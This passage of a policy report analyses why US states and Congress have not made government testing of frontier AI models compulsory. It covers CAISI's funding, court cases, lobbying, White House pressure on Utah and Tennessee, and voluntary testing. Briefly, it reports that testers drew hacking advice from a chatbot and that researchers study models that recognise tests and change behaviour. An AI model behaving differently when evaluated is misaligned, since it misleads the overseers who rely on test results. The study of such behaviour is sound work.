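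- *Trade secrets.* In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker's confidential data could be property, so the government might owe compensation for disclosing them. But Monsanto had no claim over data it had submitted in order to sell its products, knowing that the agency might disclose them. In a 2015 case about raisins, the Court refused to treat the ordinary sale of goods as a government favour of this kind, which makes *Monsanto* a less certain guide for AI. Tests on a developer's own machines would reduce the risk because officials would not hold the weights.
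- *Compelled speech.* In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could raise a similar objection to publishing its views on catastrophic risk.

The compelled-speech argument is stronger against disclosure laws than against testing laws, because a company can give a tester an account on its model without expressing an opinion. California and New York nevertheless chose published frameworks over testing, which suggests that free-speech challenges were not their drafters' main concern.

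President Trump raised the First Amendment in Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, but only against state laws that make developers disclose or report information. The recorded reasons for removing audits from SB 53 and the RAISE Act were opposition, cost and effectiveness, not constitutional doubts. Legal limits are therefore a strong explanation for the executive orders but a weak one for the statutes and bills.

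### Too few government testers

CAISI is small even by the standards of government research offices. Its counterpart in London shows what a larger one looks like.

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | $10 million from Congress; about $15 million with a temporary loan | About $80 million to $90 million |
| Staff | About 30 | About 100 |
| Access to secret expertise | Classified test environments; specialists from other agencies | Staff from the intelligence agencies; work with national security bodies |
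| Leadership in 2026 | Acting director | Interim director |
| Power to compel tests | None | None |

The UK funding range is an estimate. The Associated Press puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget, while Transformer, which counts the loan, says the UK institute has almost six times as much money as CAISI and more than three times the staff. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK institute has roughly 100 employees, the figure used to estimate CAISI's staff, and £360 million in government backing.

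IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated what CAISI would need to do the work that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan assigned to it. A minimal version would cost $26 million a year and could run basic tests for weapons and hacking risks, but would have limited ability to work with industry. A fully equipped version would cost $84 million. The administration requested $27 million for 2027. Transformer reported that some House members tried to add more funding to the AI Security and Innovation Act, but a procedural rule prevented them from authorising more than $20 million.

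Security clearances are a smaller problem for CAISI than for private auditors, because it can call on the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists original members from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. A law could assign the secret parts of a test to these agencies. Testing would still require enough people who understand frontier models, and the British institute, which pays most staff no more than £145,000 a year, has trouble recruiting them.

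A shortage of government testers would lead legislators to rely on developers' own staff or private auditors. The Romney bill's "take-home test" and the FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors are consistent with this. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, defends the FRONTIER Act partly because it would draw on specialists outside government, such as former AI company engineers and insurance experts. He also wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI so it can supply test methods while other officials handle licences and enforcement.

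A shortage of government testers does not explain the removal of private audits from SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because developers would have paid the auditors and the states would have needed few testers of their own. The Evaluation Act also goes against this explanation, since it would require highly skilled federal testers without providing money for them.

The British example further weakens the explanation that a lack of resources keeps governments from compelling tests. The UK institute has several times CAISI's resources, but it has no regulatory power, and the British government has not compelled tests. The New York Times reports that companies do not tell the institute how they train their leading models.

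Weak capacity is also partly a political choice. The White House removed a CAISI director within days and stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. The centre was later renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report relayed by CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. None of these decisions resulted from a lack of money. A small budget is a good reason to phase in compulsory tests, but only moderate evidence about why Congress has not introduced them at all.

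### No agreed passing mark

The UK institute told The New York Times that it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. Its testers needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. If one successful attack were enough to fail a model, no leading model would pass. A law that made release depend on a test would therefore have to set a minimum for the effort an attack must take, or a limit on the help a model may give beyond what a person could find elsewhere. Experts have not agreed on either threshold.

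The tests also have weaknesses that can make a dangerous model look safer than it is. IFP notes that a model's performance increasingly depends on the software that testers build around it, so they must experiment to find the setup that brings out its full ability. When a model fails, they may have to read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to learn whether the task was too hard or the test was faulty. British researchers are also studying whether models recognise a test and change their behaviour.

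AI agents, which carry out many steps without further instructions, add another difficulty. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that there was no standard process for testing how safely they act in the real world. Older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, for example, and would miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

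If this explanation is right, laws should collect information without setting a standard to meet, and many of the instruments do. SB 53 sets no standard for safety frameworks, and the Evaluation Act would leave standards to a later Congress. Anthropic also gave this reason when it asked for changes to SB 1047, saying the science was too young.

The science of testing AI models is immature, but that is a much better reason to avoid banning releases than to avoid testing. Officials can learn something from a test that has no passing mark, and CAISI has completed more than 40 such evaluations. Researchers also need results from many models before they can decide what a good result looks like. If only willing developers supply models, those results will leave out the developers officials know least about.

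### Industry opposition and competition with China

The California committee's analysis of SB 53 attributes both the removal of audits and the lower fines to opponents' concerns, which makes it the clearest evidence for this explanation. Anthropic's influence on the August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 also supports it.

Lobbying records are less informative, because companies must disclose which issues and bills they discussed with officials but not what they asked for. OpenAI's reported federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, but the increase doesn't show what the company wanted.

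Campaign money has gone to both sides. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target in a congressional race was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The New York legislature had dropped its audit requirement before either group appeared, so this spending cannot explain that decision. It could have made members of Congress more cautious in 2026, but no legislator in the record has cited it as a reason for omitting compulsory tests.

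State lawmakers, like technology companies, have opposed federal bills. On 16 June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze on state AI laws in the draft from Obernolte and Trahan, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A bill that gives federal officials more power may therefore fail because of its effect on state law, even if few people object to the tests or audits.

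Some companies moved towards supporting mandatory rules in 2026. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, some large developers supported third-party audits, and OpenAI urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. These positions make it harder to blame the lack of a federal law on united industry opposition. However, a company that supports audits by a firm it chooses may still oppose compulsory government testing.

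Opponents of regulation also cite competition with China. President Trump wrote in Executive Order 14365 that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its AI companies must be free of cumbersome rules. R Street's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* supports a single light federal standard and describes an "AI Cold War" with China. The cut from 90 days to 30 in the June order fits this reasoning, since a long review delays a launch.

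But rivalry with China was also one reason for the evaluations in the AI Action Plan and for the June export controls on Anthropic's models. Fear of China is therefore a better argument against delaying a launch than against testing, because a developer can allow tests while it prepares the launch.

This evidence is the strongest available for why audits and large fines disappeared from state bills. It is weaker for compelled testing, because neither federal testing bill has advanced far enough for opponents to amend it.

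### Federal pressure on the states

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The full text is in The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, it followed at least two failed attempts in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. The order could not repeal a state law, but it directed federal agencies to put pressure on states in four ways:

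1. *Lawsuits.* The Attorney General had 30 days to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
2. *A list.* The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, including those that may compel disclosure in breach of the First Amendment.
3. *Money.* States with laws on that list would lose part of their remaining federal broadband funding, as far as federal law allowed. Agencies would also consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
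4. *A federal standard.* The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that displaced conflicting state laws.

The order also called for a proposal to Congress, which the administration published on 20 March 2026. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress bar states from regulating AI development and create no new federal rulemaking body for AI. It also recommends that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand frontier models, "including through consultation with frontier AI model developers". If Congress followed these recommendations, states could not compel tests, and there would be no new federal regulator to compel them. Existing agencies could still do so, and both federal testing bills would use one, the Energy Department in the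 Evaluation Act and the NSA in Gottheimer's bill.

#### Utah's HB 286

The administration also intervened directly in state legislatures. HB 286, from the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, would have covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties falling on those earning at least $500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, as well as a child protection plan for popular chatbots that minors were likely to use, and to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. It would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue. Broadband Breakfast's account of the bill mentions no government test.

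On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Utah a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the proposal "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* reported that White House officials had also spoken to Fiefia several times and told him that no changes would help. A group of Republican state lawmakers wrote in a joint letter that they were "deeply concerned" by the pressure on Utah and other states (quoted by the law firm Mintz, 2026).

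The bill failed within weeks. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) says the House set it aside on a motion from the Republican majority leader and never held a final vote, but Broadband Breakfast says it failed in the Senate. The House speaker said he understood the administration's concerns, which suggests that the memo mattered, but he did not say that it decided the outcome.

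The evidence from Tennessee is more direct. Senator Ken Yager, also a Republican, told a committee on 7 April that his bill "was amended at the suggestion of the White House" after a phone call that morning. Axios reported that his bill and one in Nebraska originally resembled the California and New York transparency laws but now covered only chatbots. This is consistent with Executive Order 14365, which directed the administration's drafters not to propose displacing state child safety laws.

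#### What the pressure can explain

These cases show that the administration opposed even disclosure duties, at least in states its own party controlled. State legislators who saw HB 286 fail had little reason to propose compulsory tests.

Executive Order 14365 could not have played a larger role, because New York removed audits from its bill in June 2025 and California did the same in September, months before the order. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order and signed the weaker amended version a week after the March framework came out. She might have wanted to avoid a dispute with Washington, but the objection quoted from her memorandum was that the bill was too vague.

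Illinois is a clear exception, since its legislature passed SB 315, which requires annual audits, several months after the order. A New York legislator proposed audits again in July. Federal pressure is therefore a strong explanation for what happened in Utah, Tennessee and probably Nebraska, but a weak one elsewhere. It also cannot explain why Congress, which does not depend on federal grants, had not passed its own testing law.

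### Voluntary cooperation

Since 2024, developers have let government testers try models before release, sometimes with the safeguards removed. Legislators may consider this voluntary system sufficient, which would explain why both bills to establish CAISI in statute write it into law without adding compulsion. The House Science Committee approved one of them, Obernolte's, in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Executive Order 14409 also fits this explanation.

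The British experience supports the view that cooperation can achieve a lot. In April 2026 the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety tests, though it had no legal right to the model. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and The New York Times says security experts cited them widely.

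But cooperation did not give every part of the US government access. IFP reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting about the model. A legal duty to notify officials and supply the model would have given them more time to prepare, provided the testers shared their findings.

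Cooperation also leaves developers in control of the terms. Officials who rely on consent may not learn how a company trained its model. Gottheimer's bill would require the company to tell them. The Associated Press notes that OpenAI and Anthropic can limit the access of the private evaluators they have promoted, or stop using them.

Proposals for compulsory testing increased in the second half of 2026, as would be expected if confidence in voluntary testing had kept Congress from requiring it and that confidence then fell. But no major developer had publicly withdrawn from CAISI's programme by then. The Hugging Face attack and the June jailbreak instead raised doubts about whether existing tests were good enough, which is as much a reason to improve the tests as to make them compulsory.

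The evidence for this explanation is moderate. The sponsors of the voluntary bills accepted cooperation as a basis for federal testing, but the bills don't show that they would have preferred compulsion if developers had refused. Some sponsors may have chosen voluntary testing because it was the only kind that could pass.

### Sound policy or failure?

Supporters of the cautious approach can accept most of these explanations and still think legislators reached the right result. King, for example, considers it a mistake to write today's technical standards into a statute, because they might not suit future models. Without an agreed passing mark, an official with power over releases might also favour one company over another.

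The worry about favouritism became more serious in 2026, when CAISI's officials began reporting informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. Some critics feared the administration might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others argued the move could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. People who distrust the current administration have a reason not to give it more control over models, even if they want stricter safety rules.

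Critics of the cautious approach reply that even without a testing law, officials already have too much discretion, as the private letter to Anthropic and the unpublished review framework suggest. A statute could set out the procedure and require officials to publish a summary of their findings. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that decisions of such consequence should be explained to the public.

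Rishi Sunak, who founded the UK institute as prime minister, told The New York Times that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework." His government left testing voluntary, so his remark supports independent testing more than compulsory testing. No major US developer is publicly known to have refused a government test. Critics can answer that refusals would probably stay secret, since the agreements are unpublished and CAISI no longer reports what it tests.

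The two sides disagree more about who should control releases than about testing. A law that guaranteed federal testers access for a fixed period, without letting them block the release, would not need a passing mark and would limit the delay. It might still make developers less willing to share models early, and officials who found a serious danger could not stop the release.
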